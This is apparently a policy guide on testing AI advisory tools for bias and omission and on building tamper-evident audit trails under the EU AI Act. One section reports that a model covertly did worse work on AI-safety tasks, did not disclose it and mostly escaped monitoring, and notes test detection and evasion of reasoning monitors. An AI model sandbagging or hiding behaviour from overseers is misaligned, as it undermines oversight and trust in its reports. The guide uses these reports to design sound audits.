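An answer can be neutral without covering a broad range of views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that scores on OvertonBench, which measures this breadth, have a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A cautious, middle-ground answer may offend nobody and still leave out the views of several groups, so a buyer who checks only for a neutral tone could choose the tool that omits more.

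Some omissions result from how people word the prompt. On a separate test by Fu and colleagues, a small model's average score for covering the reference perspectives rose from 16.6 to 27.2 when the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives, and to 46.7 after special training. An office should therefore test the tool with the prompt its staff will use, since the provider's best prompt may make the tool look better than it will be in practice.

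### DOCKETBench and comments on proposed rules

DOCKETBench, which is closer to the work of a ministry, tests whether a model can anticipate what the public will say about a proposed rule. For *DOCKET*, a project led from Stanford University, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026, covering 44 agencies. They used language models to split the comments into separate claims, such as a request to exempt small firms, and to link each claim to the provision it addressed. They grouped near-identical comments and counted each group once, so that a campaign with 50,000 copies of a letter would not outweigh the other comments.

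The benchmark uses 558 rulemakings with 43,371 distinct claims. The model under test receives the provisions of the proposed rule, but not the comments, and predicts the claims. GPT-4o mini then judges whether each predicted claim makes the same point as a real claim, the opposite point, or a point that is only related or different.

| Model | Model's claims that a commenter also made (validity) | Commenters' claims that the model also made (coverage) | Agreement with government commenters | Agreement with labour unions | Agreement with labour unions, using personas |
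|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 68% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 65% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 66% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 47% | 26% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 35.1% | 68% | 46% | 36% |

Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched something a commenter had written. More than half addressed a topic that commenters had raised but made a point that none had made. The models were much better at imitating the form of the comments, with 65% to 82% of their argument types and stylistic features also appearing in real ones. An official who judged the output by how authentic it sounded would overrate it.

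The models were also less critical of the agency's plan than commenters were. Of GPT-5 mini's claims, 86% called for changes to the proposal and 5% opposed it, compared with 44% and 30% of commenters' claims. The model used procedural arguments in 60% of its claims, compared with 16% for commenters, and rarely used moral arguments or personal experience. An agency that used this model to prepare for a consultation would expect requests for changes and underestimate how many people would reject the proposal outright.

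#### Whose side the models take

The agreement figures show how often a model and a commenter take the same side when both make a point about the same thing, which is the case for 21% to 33% of the models' claims. The highest figure, 68% with government commenters, and the lowest, 26% with labour unions, come from different models. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the lowest figure, agreed with government commenters only 47% of the time. For GPT-5, the most capable model tested, the gap between the two groups was five points, which could be chance.

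Unions' positions are also unpopular with other commenters. In a comparison of claims from different rulemakings of the same agency, people's claims agreed with unions' claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23% to 36% of the time. The main text of *DOCKET* says that the models side with unions even less than people do, but its appendix concludes that the models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. A direct comparison within the same rulemakings had only six pairs involving unions, which is too few to show which conclusion is right.

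The omissions were spread fairly evenly across groups. Each group's share of the matched claims was close to that expected by chance, so the models missed most of what every group said.

#### Why personas did not repair the gap

To broaden coverage, Spangher and colleagues had models write as seven personas, such as a union or a company, and pooled the results. Coverage rose by 12 to 27 points, mostly because the models wrote several times as many claims. Validity changed by at most 2.2 points. The claims a model wrote as a particular group matched that group's real claims hardly more often than they matched other groups' claims. Agreement with unions rose for some models and fell for others.

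The personas changed which side the model took but gave it little knowledge of what each group cares about. This supports using this kind of role-play only to decide whom to consult. The researchers used one simple prompt for each persona, so a more elaborate method might work better.

Information improved validity more than role-play did. When GPT-5 received facts from comments on other rules, its validity rose from 18% to 25%, but its coverage fell from 38% to 29%. Reporting only validity would hide the drop in coverage.

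#### The limits of AI judges

A test with more than a million pairs of claims needs an automatic judge, and the choice of judge affects the result. Four other models confirmed only 18% to 33% of GPT-4o mini's "opposing" verdicts and mostly labelled these pairs "related". With two other judges, unions still ranked lowest, but the ranking of the models by overall agreement changed. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the verdicts agreed with GPT-4o mini on 87% of them.

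An AI judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. In an earlier step, a model judged whether an agency's response addressed a particular comment. It agreed with human labels 67% of the time at first, and 96% once the prompt specified that a response can address people on both sides of an issue. An office that uses an AI judge should have a person recheck a random sample of its verdicts, with extra cases from any category that strongly affects the conclusion.

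### Minority opinions in summaries

DOCKETBench does not measure how well a model summarises comments that it can read. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on that task. Two of its questions, about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, each received 1,000 written opinions from people in the United States. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'.

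Every model's summaries represented these self-described minorities less well than they represented everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. These gaps are small, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality.

The researchers then defined minorities by content, using software to pick out opinions with an unusual meaning. Summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, while for randomly chosen opinions the difference was at most 0.002. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%, so a test for only one kind will miss most of the other. Some people who felt alone had written something common, for example that they needed more data to judge the tariffs. One participant with a rare argument, that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, did not feel in the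 minority.

AI judges again agreed only weakly with people. The correlation between general-purpose models' ratings and people's ratings of the same summaries stayed below 0.4. A judge that the researchers trained on human ratings reached about 0.48, and the gaps above depend on its ratings.

An office can run a simpler test on a past consultation. Officials choose an objection that only a few responses raised, note who raised it, and check whether the tool's summary mentions it. They should use as many responses as the tool will process in practice. In the 2025 study, the summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100, but not beyond that.

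### Evidence of tilt in language models

A model can also name every option and still favour one for a bad reason, such as its place in the list. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by having them compare pairs of items in both orders. Reversing the order changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. On multiple-choice opinion questions, the models picked the first answer 77% to 79% of the time, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

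A model's early preference can also persist. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek play a game with two planets that were equally likely to yield gold. The models almost always visited the first-named planet first. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet in at least 80 of 100 rounds in at least 90% of games, whereas people split their visits about evenly. The game is far removed from policy advice, but many options papers list business as usual first, so a tool that prefers the first item would favour the default.

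Models also tend to favour AI in their recommendations. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for the five best investments, subjects to study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows what the right share would be, and the researchers asked for the best current choices, which may favour a fashionable field.

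A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Models estimated salaries from job details, and their estimates rose by about 10% when researchers replaced an ordinary job title with an AI-related one and left the location, industry and other details unchanged. In official records, the AI jobs in these matched pairs paid only 2.7% more. A ministry that asks how to shorten a queue should therefore check whether its tool ranks an AI system above a non-AI system with the same cost and effect.

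There is less direct evidence of status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is already in place. Huang and colleagues tested it together with three related biases, such as giving weight to money already spent, and reported a combined result. Warning the models about these biases made their answers slightly worse, so telling a model to ignore the status quo does not replace testing it.

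Economists often explain people's status quo bias by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that ChatGPT gave losses only about 10% more weight than gains without other material in the prompt. When the prompt included research on how people behave, ChatGPT copied the behaviour described. It accepted 51% more lotteries with one paper in the prompt than with another, and a study of fewer than 50 people influenced it about as much as one of more than 10,000. A tool might therefore look neutral when tested without documents but favour the default once staff attach ten years of memos defending that default.

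Some of these findings may be out of date. The two studies of order used models from 2024 and 2025, and DOCKETBench and the minority study included nothing newer than the GPT-5 generation. In DOCKETBench, GPT-5 was more even-handed towards unions than the older models but had the lowest validity of the five models. Trabelsi and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from 2026, and all 11 models in their study overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for similar jobs. The older results are best used as a list of faults to look for in a current tool, because the percentages may no longer hold.

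### The label-swap test

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how they would invest an inheritance. Some participants read that the money was already in one of the investments, and that investment tended to become more popular. The same design works for an advisory tool:

1. Describe every option in equal detail.
2. Ask the tool to rank the options, many times and in a new conversation each time, without saying which is current policy.
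3. Repeat this with the label "current policy" on one option, then on another, until each has had it.
4. Rotate the order, so that each option appears equally often in each position.
5. Compare how often each option comes first with and without the label.

Suppose the county tests four options for Route 14. In these invented figures, the on-request bus comes first in 41% of 200 runs without the label and in 62% of 200 runs with it. The gap is 21 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

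1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.41 × 0.59/200) = 0.096

or about 10 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 11 and 31 points, too large to put down to chance. With only 50 runs of each kind, the margin would be about 19 points and the same gap would be barely distinguishable from chance.

A gap may not be bias, because keeping a current policy avoids the cost of switching. The tester can remove this advantage by stating in every run that the present contracts are ending and that all four options would cost the same to set up. If the label still raises an option's rank, the tool is giving the default undisclosed weight. If the label lowers the rank, the tool is marking options down for being current policy.

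The margin of error applies only to the question tested. Four hundred runs about one bus line are weak evidence of how the tool handles housing, so an office should spread its runs over a range of real decisions and report the gap for each. To test a tool that advises on individual cases, the tester can keep the facts of a claim fixed and change only the sentence that describes what the office usually does.

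### A gap that monitoring missed

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported giving its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as research on AI safety or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capability research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this behaviour.

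A reviewer who saw only one weak piece of work could reasonably have taken it for an honest failure. OpenAI saw the pattern when it compared results across the two descriptions. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

This is not evidence that models do worse work on policies they disfavour, but an office can check for it in the same way. It can present one option as the minister's plan in half of the runs and as a campaign group's proposal in the other half, then have someone grade the analyses without knowing which label each run used. If the tool carefully estimates the cost of the minister's plan but produces only two vague paragraphs on the campaigners' version, checking only how it ranks the options might not reveal the difference.

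### What a passed test does not show

A tool that passes on one topic may fail on another. In the minority study, the gap for tariffs was up to four times as large as the gap for AI, with the same models and method. An office that tested its tool on transport should test it again before using it for housing or benefits.

A pass also applies only to the version the office tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed essentially no gap on the matched research tasks, so testing Sol would not have revealed the fault in Astra. The office should rerun its tests whenever the provider replaces the model or office staff change the standing instructions or the documents the tool searches.

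The model may also detect that it is being tested. The news site Transformer reports that references to being tested appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in Sol's, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought its tests were less informative as a result. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a label-swap test and still favour the default in daily use.

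Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably solve this problem. OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mainly when testers told them to.

To make a test harder for the tool to recognise, testers should reuse real requests from past work, send them through an ordinary staff account and spread them over several weeks, because 400 nearly identical questions in one afternoon look like a test. They can also compare the results with advice the tool has already given. If current policy came first in 40% of the test runs but in 75% of the advice on similar questions last year, the office should find out why before it relies on the test.

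## Building an audit trail that can reconstruct the advice

An office needs records of last year's advice to compare it with a tool's test results. Courts reviewing decisions and claimants contesting them need the same records. The records are good enough if a stranger could use them a year later, without help from anyone involved, to establish what the official asked, what the tool returned, what the official saw and what the official then did.

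An office can run this test itself before a judge does. It picks 20 decisions from the previous year, gives the stored records to a colleague from another department, and counts how many the colleague can reconstruct.

### The fields of a record

Ordinary software logs often record too little to reconstruct the advice. Piernot and Jankov (2026) explain in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that organisations often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the later processing that shaped the result.

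The table lists the fields an office needs, filled in for an invented request about Route 14. Hidden instructions are text that the provider or the office places before every request and that users normally can't see.

| Field | Entry | What it tells a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 0417, 9 March 2026, 10:42 | The advice came a week before the decision |
| Question | What should the county do when the Route 14 contract ends? | The officer asked an open question |
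| Prompt as sent | "List the county's options for Route 14 and rank them by cost per passenger." | The software or the officer had narrowed the question to cost |
| Hidden instructions | "Show at most three options. Prefer options that need no new tender." | The tool favoured renewal before it read any document |
| Model and version | The provider's model name, version of 3 February 2026 | Which test results apply |
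| Settings | Temperature 0.7, web search off | How far the answer could vary, and that it used no outside sources |
| Documents retrieved | Passenger counts for 2021–2025, present contract, 2023 bus strategy | The parish council's survey was not among them |
| Full output | Six options with costs, stored word for word | What the tool produced before any filtering |
| Shown to the officer | Renewal, renewal with fewer buses, on-request bus | What the officer could choose from |
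| Generated but not shown | Shared service, taxi subsidy, two-day service; removed by the limit of three | Nobody had judged these options on their merits |
| Edits | Officer raised the cost of the on-request bus from £640,000 to £690,000 after a call to the depot | Who changed the figure, and why |
| Decision and reasons | Head of transport, 16 March: renew for two years, because the operator cannot staff an on-request bus before 2028 (letter of 2 March) | Who decided, and on what evidence |

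The full record shows that the county never considered sharing a service with its neighbour, and that an instruction to avoid new tenders tilted the ranking. Someone who had only the last row would miss both facts and think the county had chosen renewal for a sound practical reason. The reason may well be sound, but a councillor who knows the rest can ask for the comparison to be done again.

For a tool that scores individual cases, the office should store the value of every input, the score, the threshold and a copy of the model. An auditor can then recalculate the score, which the Dutch regulator could not do for the early years of the childcare benefits model.

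The records must also connect to each other. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends a log of each use of the model, an identifier for each version of the data, and a unique number for each run that produced a model. With these, an auditor can trace a doubtful score back to the data behind it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart does not prove human oversight. It asks for evidence that includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

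Some of these fields may already be official records. According to the Australian Government's *Transparency and explainability*, prompts, inputs and raw outputs may count as Commonwealth records, which agencies must keep for periods that the National Archives sets.

The first list of fields will be incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international logging standard, states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. An office should repeat the 20-decision test after a few months and add fields for any information its colleague could not find.

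### Showing that nobody has changed a record

A complete record is weak evidence if the office could have rewritten it after a complaint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record, and proposes append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not alter or delete them. An administrator with enough access may still be able to alter or delete entries, but tamper evidence lets an outsider detect the change.

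The audit trail relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

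#### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record and the fingerprint before it:

1. The software calculates fingerprint 1 from record 1.
2. It joins record 2 to fingerprint 1 and calculates fingerprint 2 from both.
3. It joins record 3 to fingerprint 2 and calculates fingerprint 3, and so on.
4. Every evening it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the office, such as the national audit office.

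Suppose someone edits record 2 in June to make it look as if the officer had seen the taxi subsidy. Record 2 no longer matches fingerprint 2. The forger can calculate a new fingerprint 2, but fingerprint 3 depends on the old one, so the forger must also replace fingerprint 3 and every fingerprint after it. A forger who controls the whole log can do this in seconds. But the last fingerprint will then differ from the copy at the audit office, which the forger can't change.

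Step 4 is therefore essential, because without it a hash chain protects the log from everyone except the people who run it. The outside copy can be simple. From 1995 the US company Surety printed a fingerprint of its customers' records in *The New York Times* every week, so a forger would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of security in systems of AI agents, suggests a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly. That also works, but most offices don't need it if an independent body already keeps the fingerprints.

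#### Merkle trees

A chain is inconvenient for checking a single record. If a claimant wants proof that one record is unchanged, a checker has to recalculate every later link up to the next fingerprint that the audit office holds. In a large system that could mean handling thousands of records about other people.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For eight records with the fingerprints *a* to *h*, the software joins *a* and *b* and calculates a fingerprint of the pair, *ab*. It does the same to produce *cd*, *ef* and *gh*. It then combines these four into *abcd* and *efgh*, and combines those two into one fingerprint, the root. The office deposits the root with the outside body.

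To prove that the third record is unchanged, the office hands over that record and the fingerprints *d*, *ab* and *efgh*. The checker calculates *c* from the record, then combines *c* with *d* to get *cd*, *cd* with *ab* to get *abcd*, and *abcd* with *efgh*. If the result equals the deposited root, the record is the one the office stored at the time.

A log of eight records requires three fingerprints because 8 = 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Twenty fingerprints are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, and the claimant learns nothing from them about the other million cases.

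#### Missing and false records

Neither method can recover information that was never recorded. A fingerprint could not have filled the gap in the Dutch tax authority's training records, and a chain would have helped with the deleted nationality searches only if the software had logged them.

An office can make omissions harder by having the software store each request before it displays the answer, so that no answer appears without a record. It can also compare the log with the provider's invoice. If the provider bills for 5,200 requests and the log contains 5,000, someone has to explain the other 200. This comparison covers only requests made through the office's own account.

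A record can also be false from the start. If the head of transport writes that the operator's letter settled the matter but never opened the letter, the hash chain will preserve the false statement. A reviewer has to check the statement against another source, such as the document system's log of who opened the file.

### Why rerunning the model may give a different answer

Putting the same prompt to the same language model again often fails to reproduce the original answer, so even long answers are worth storing for auditors.

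Because the model chooses text fragments randomly and each choice affects later ones, a second run is unlikely to repeat an answer exactly. If an answer has 500 fragments and each has a 99% chance of matching, the chance that the whole text matches is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The recommendation may stay the same when the wording changes, but if two options were close, the second run may put the other one first.

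An office can set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable fragment every time, but the answer may still vary with computing conditions. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the last digits. For example, standard computer arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Providers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. If two fragments are almost equally probable, such a small difference can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows then differs too.

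The old version may also no longer exist. Piernot and Jankov point out that even an unchanged model can behave differently when its inputs and the software around it change. For example, if the archive has gained ten documents since March, the tool may retrieve different ones for the same prompt.

The full output is the most important field to store, followed by everything the model received: the complete prompt, the hidden instructions and the exact text of the retrieved passages. A link to a document is not enough, because someone may edit the document. An office that runs an open model on its own computers can also archive the model file and the software, which gives it a much better chance of reproducing an answer.

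Reruns can still show how typical the recorded answer was. If the old version is still available, an auditor can send the Route 14 prompt 100 times and count how often renewal comes first. A result of 95 would mean that the recorded answer was typical, while 52 would mean that the tool was almost as likely to put another option first. An office can avoid relying on the provider to keep the old version available by running important requests five or ten times on the day and storing all the answers.

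### What the AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs, but they apply only to high-risk tools. For most listed public-sector uses, they apply from December 2027. The July 2026 amendments did not change their wording, according to the list of changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be built so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and let deployers monitor its operation.

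The article requires specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act sets no such minimum for a benefits tool, so the tool's log need not name the official who checked a fraud score.

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to do the same with the logs they control, to monitor the system, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

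Six months is too short for many public decisions. An office that deleted its logs after six months would always fail the one-year test. In the humanities-grants case, officials testified nine months after the grants had ended, and Michigan's fraud findings reached back up to six years. Six months is a minimum, so an office can argue that an appropriate period for keeping a benefits tool's logs lasts until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed.

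### The standards behind the logging duty

Article 12 leaves the details to technical standards. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two of them fit together. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out how to log an AI system. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products following it meet the corresponding legal requirement.

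The European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is still a draft. It is dated May 2026 and went to national standards bodies for comment that month. CEN, the European standards organisation that is developing it, lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the high-risk duties begin.

The international standard is further along than the European version. It had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith. The German standards body DIN now gives the standard's title as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This suggests the international text is finished or nearly so, but the page still lists the European version as a project. A buyer who reads "compliant with ISO/IEC 24970" in a sales brochure should ask which text the provider used.

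The European text may also reach publication with known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards. If the consultation result is positive, the standard skips the formal vote, and the comments have to wait for the next version.

#### Traceability of a product

For the purposes of Article 12, the European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from automatic logs. The account is sufficient if a competent authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

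A tool can pass this check and still give bad advice. The invented Route 14 tool was the version the county had bought, and it worked as its maker intended, including its limit of three options. The definition also doesn't include the claimant or a court among those who should be able to verify anything. This makes sense in a product-safety law, where the main concern is a system that malfunctions or changes after approval, but a reader may instead want to know whether the official considered the alternatives.

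The international draft similarly calls risk the "primary driver" and requires providers to choose which events to log according to risk. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, shows that the information to log is mostly error codes, their severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with context such as times and user IDs.

The draft nevertheless lists outputs, decisions and manually added notes as possible contents of a log, and it gives a user's override as an example of an event. The table estimates what a log would capture if a provider followed the drafts without adding anything.

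| Event | Would the log capture it? |
|---|---|
| The tool fails to read a payslip | Yes, as an error |
| An official rejects a recommendation | Probably, as an override |
| An official accepts a recommendation without opening the file | It would show the request and the output, but not the lack of review |
| The software drops three of six options | Only if the provider has classed this as a relevant event |
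| An official gives reasons for the decision | Only if the office adds a field for them |

Software designed to show only three options drops the rest as part of normal operation, so no error occurs and nothing triggers a log entry. An official's reasons are usually kept in a different system. An office therefore has to specify fields for both the discarded options and the reasons itself. The international draft requires the provider's technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for choosing which events to log, so the documentation is a good place to look for gaps. If it does not mention discarded outputs, the buyer should assume that the tool does not keep them.

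Most policy-level tools are not on the high-risk list, so neither the Act nor the standards require logs for them. A ministry can still use the fields in the Route 14 record.

### When the supplier holds the evidence

The authority has to justify its decision, but its suppliers may hold much of the evidence. Piernot and Jankov note that the software vendor, the cloud provider, the developer of the underlying model and others may each hold one piece. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* makes the same observation and concludes that an audit trail must work across organisations even when some information is missing.

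An office can keep the most important part of the audit trail, the complete record of requests and replies, by sending every request through its own server. The server stores each request before passing it to the AI provider, and stores each reply before showing it to the official. The office then has its own copy even if the provider goes bankrupt or deletes its logs.

This server cannot record what happens on the provider's side, such as hidden instructions the provider adds or a filter that removes part of the answer. The provider may treat these as trade secrets. As a compromise, the provider could deposit a fingerprint of its instructions whenever it changes them. If a court later orders disclosure, anyone can check whether the disclosed text was in use on the day the advice was given. Until then, the office doesn't know what the instructions contain.

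Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs. The authority that uses the system is not a party to that agreement, so it has to secure access to the logs in its own contract.

### Agents that take many steps

An agentic system may take hundreds of steps before it gives advice. For Route 14, one agent might plan the work and assign the archive search to a second agent and the cost estimates to a third. If the cost agent assumes that every on-request trip needs a separate vehicle, it can rule out on-request service before the official sees anything. A log that stored only the official's request and the final report would not show this.

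*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for the audit trail. It says developers should build logs that record inputs, calls to other software, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Deployers should configure the logs for their own use and protect them from tampering. When agents from several organisations work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping the trail coherent.

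The rejected plans matter most here because they are the agents' equivalent of options that were generated but not shown. But they are less reliable evidence than the rest of the log, such as the record of database calls, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice.

Each step in the trail needs its own number and the number of the step that caused it. An auditor can then start from the phrase "on-request bus: too expensive" in the final report and follow the numbers back to the cost agent's assumption, without reading the other 300 steps. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* recommends recording every hand-off between agents in this way, and adds that such logs can expose a "reviewer" agent that approves everything it receives.

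The method depends on all communication passing through the coordinating software. If one agent leaves a note in a shared folder and another reads it, the link between them may be missing from the log. Offices should therefore restrict agents to channels that the software records, though this limits what the agents can do.

### Personal data and deletion

A complete log of benefit decisions contains people's incomes, illnesses and family disputes, often in more detail than the original file because it also holds the tool's inferences. Hackers may target the log, and colleagues in other departments may be tempted to look through it. It also shows how long each official spent on each case, so staff will want to know whether managers may use it to assess them.

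Offices can reduce the danger by storing a case number instead of a name and keeping the key that links the two separately. They can also restrict access to the log and record each time someone opens it. According to VDE's summary of the draft standard, third parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

However, removing too much data makes the tool harder to audit. If the office deletes nationality from every record, nobody can check whether the tool treated nationalities differently. It is better to keep sensitive fields under stricter access, with a fixed deletion date and a written reason for it.

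Removing any record from a hash chain would break its links. To allow deletion, the office can keep the text outside the chain and put only the text's fingerprint inside. When the retention period ends, the office deletes the text and leaves the fingerprint, which removes the person's details and keeps the chain intact.

Short entries can be easy to work out from their fingerprints. If a field can contain only "approve" or "refuse", anyone can calculate both fingerprints and see which one matches. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number when it deletes the text.

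### The cost of keeping everything

Logging also costs money and, according to the international draft, adds complexity and can slow a system down. For text, storage is a small part of the cost. If an office makes 2,000 requests a day on 250 days a year, and each record takes up 200 kilobytes, it will produce 500,000 records a year. These take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

If each request retrieves 20 scanned files of 5 megabytes each, and the office stores a new copy every time, storage rises to 50 terabytes a year. Most requests will use the same files, so the software can store each version once and put its fingerprint in the record.

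Staff time is a larger expense than storage. Someone has to answer requests for access, remove other people's details before disclosure and investigate gaps in the record. If a log grows so large that nobody looks at it, the office has paid for storage without gaining oversight. The office could keep the full record of every decision but have people read only a random sample each month, plus every case that leads to a complaint.

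### Officials who avoid the record

Strict logging may also push officials towards tools that keep no record. An official who expects tentative questions to end up in a newspaper can ask a chatbot on a private phone instead. The office's log then covers the harmless requests but omits the ones that shaped the decision. The German digital minister's chatbot sessions show how easily such use can fall outside the record.

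Officials have a fair argument for some privacy. They need to test bad ideas before rejecting them, and they may stop asking a tool for the strongest objections to the minister's plan if an opponent could publish the answer. But a rule that exempts all "preliminary" use would exempt most of what matters, because options disappear at that stage.

The office could reconcile these interests by keeping everything from the start but at first giving access only to auditors and courts. It would open the record to others after the decision or a fixed period. It could delete exploratory chats after a short time if they contribute nothing to a decision. Once an official copies text from a chat into a case file or an options paper, the record of that chat should move into the file and stay there as long as the decision does. Officials would still have to trust the restrictions to hold, and a court may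 order earlier disclosure.

The approved tool must also be good enough that people want to use it. If it is two years behind the free app on their phones, a ban on that app will be hard to enforce. Blocking other chatbots on work computers prevents casual use but does not affect private phones.

The office can add a line to the sign-off where the official lists any other AI tool that contributed to the decision. Omitting a tool then becomes a false statement instead of an oversight, and an investigator can compare the list with emails and witness accounts. An official willing to lie can still leave the line blank.

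## Giving explanations that can be checked

An audit trail shows a tool's inputs and outputs, but not which input made the difference or whether the decision was right. People use the word "explanation" for both the cause of the output, which is whatever produced it, and the justification for the decision, which is the facts and rules that make it correct.

Suppose a tool picks a benefit claim for review because the claimant lives in a district with many past errors. The official then refuses the claim because two payslips are missing. A letter that mentioned only the payslips could give a legally sound reason for the refusal but leave out that the district prompted the review, and that claimants in other districts never had to produce their payslips.

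Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares explaining AI decisions with how courts explain theirs. Judges are expected to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not to report which of their neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report that the expert has decided. Górski concludes that a technical account of a credit score is not enough for the person refused a loan.

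A public authority that gave only justifications could invent them after making a decision. ChatGPT's reasons for cancelling humanities grants, each under 120 characters, show how easy that is. The authority therefore also needs to record what caused the decision, and to keep that record separate from the justification in the file.

### What each reader needs

| Reader | Question | What would answer it |
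|---|---|---|
| Official | Should I follow this advice in this case? | The inputs that mattered most, and what the tool could not take into account |
| Affected person | What counted against me, and what can I do about it? | The facts used, the rule applied, and the evidence that could change the decision |
| Court | Was the decision lawful, and is the stated reason the real one? | The legal grounds, the stored record, and a way to test the tool |
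| Public | Should the government use this tool at all? | Its purpose, what it predicts, and who gains or loses from its use |

The needs of the person affected by a decision are the easiest to underestimate. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) say that a notice must let people understand how the authority reached its decision and what they must present to contest it. What they present can include facts the tool never considered. For example, if the law grants treatment for "medical necessity", a patient must be able to prove necessity with evidence that was not among the tool's inputs.

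### What governments owe people when they rely on predictions

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk asks what different explanations give people the power to do. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in someone's circumstances that would have produced a different result. Its defenders say it gives people control over their lives because they can plan around the decision. Pamuk agrees that it helps people reach their goal, but argues that it also increases the state's power over them.

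Pamuk imagines a child-protection tool that tells parents how to get their child back. It might advise them to keep appointments, but it might also advise them to stop drinking or move. Parents could hardly refuse, and they could not examine the rule behind the advice. Whoever chooses among the many possible counterfactuals therefore steers what the parents do. Pamuk calls this "empowering subjection" but still considers it a form of subjection.

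In Pamuk's view, citizens need a justification of the whole system that explains why the government set it up, why it optimises a particular measure, how well it does so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. They can then dispute these choices politically. Publishing the technical details isn't enough, Pamuk argues, because most people need experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that build the tools.

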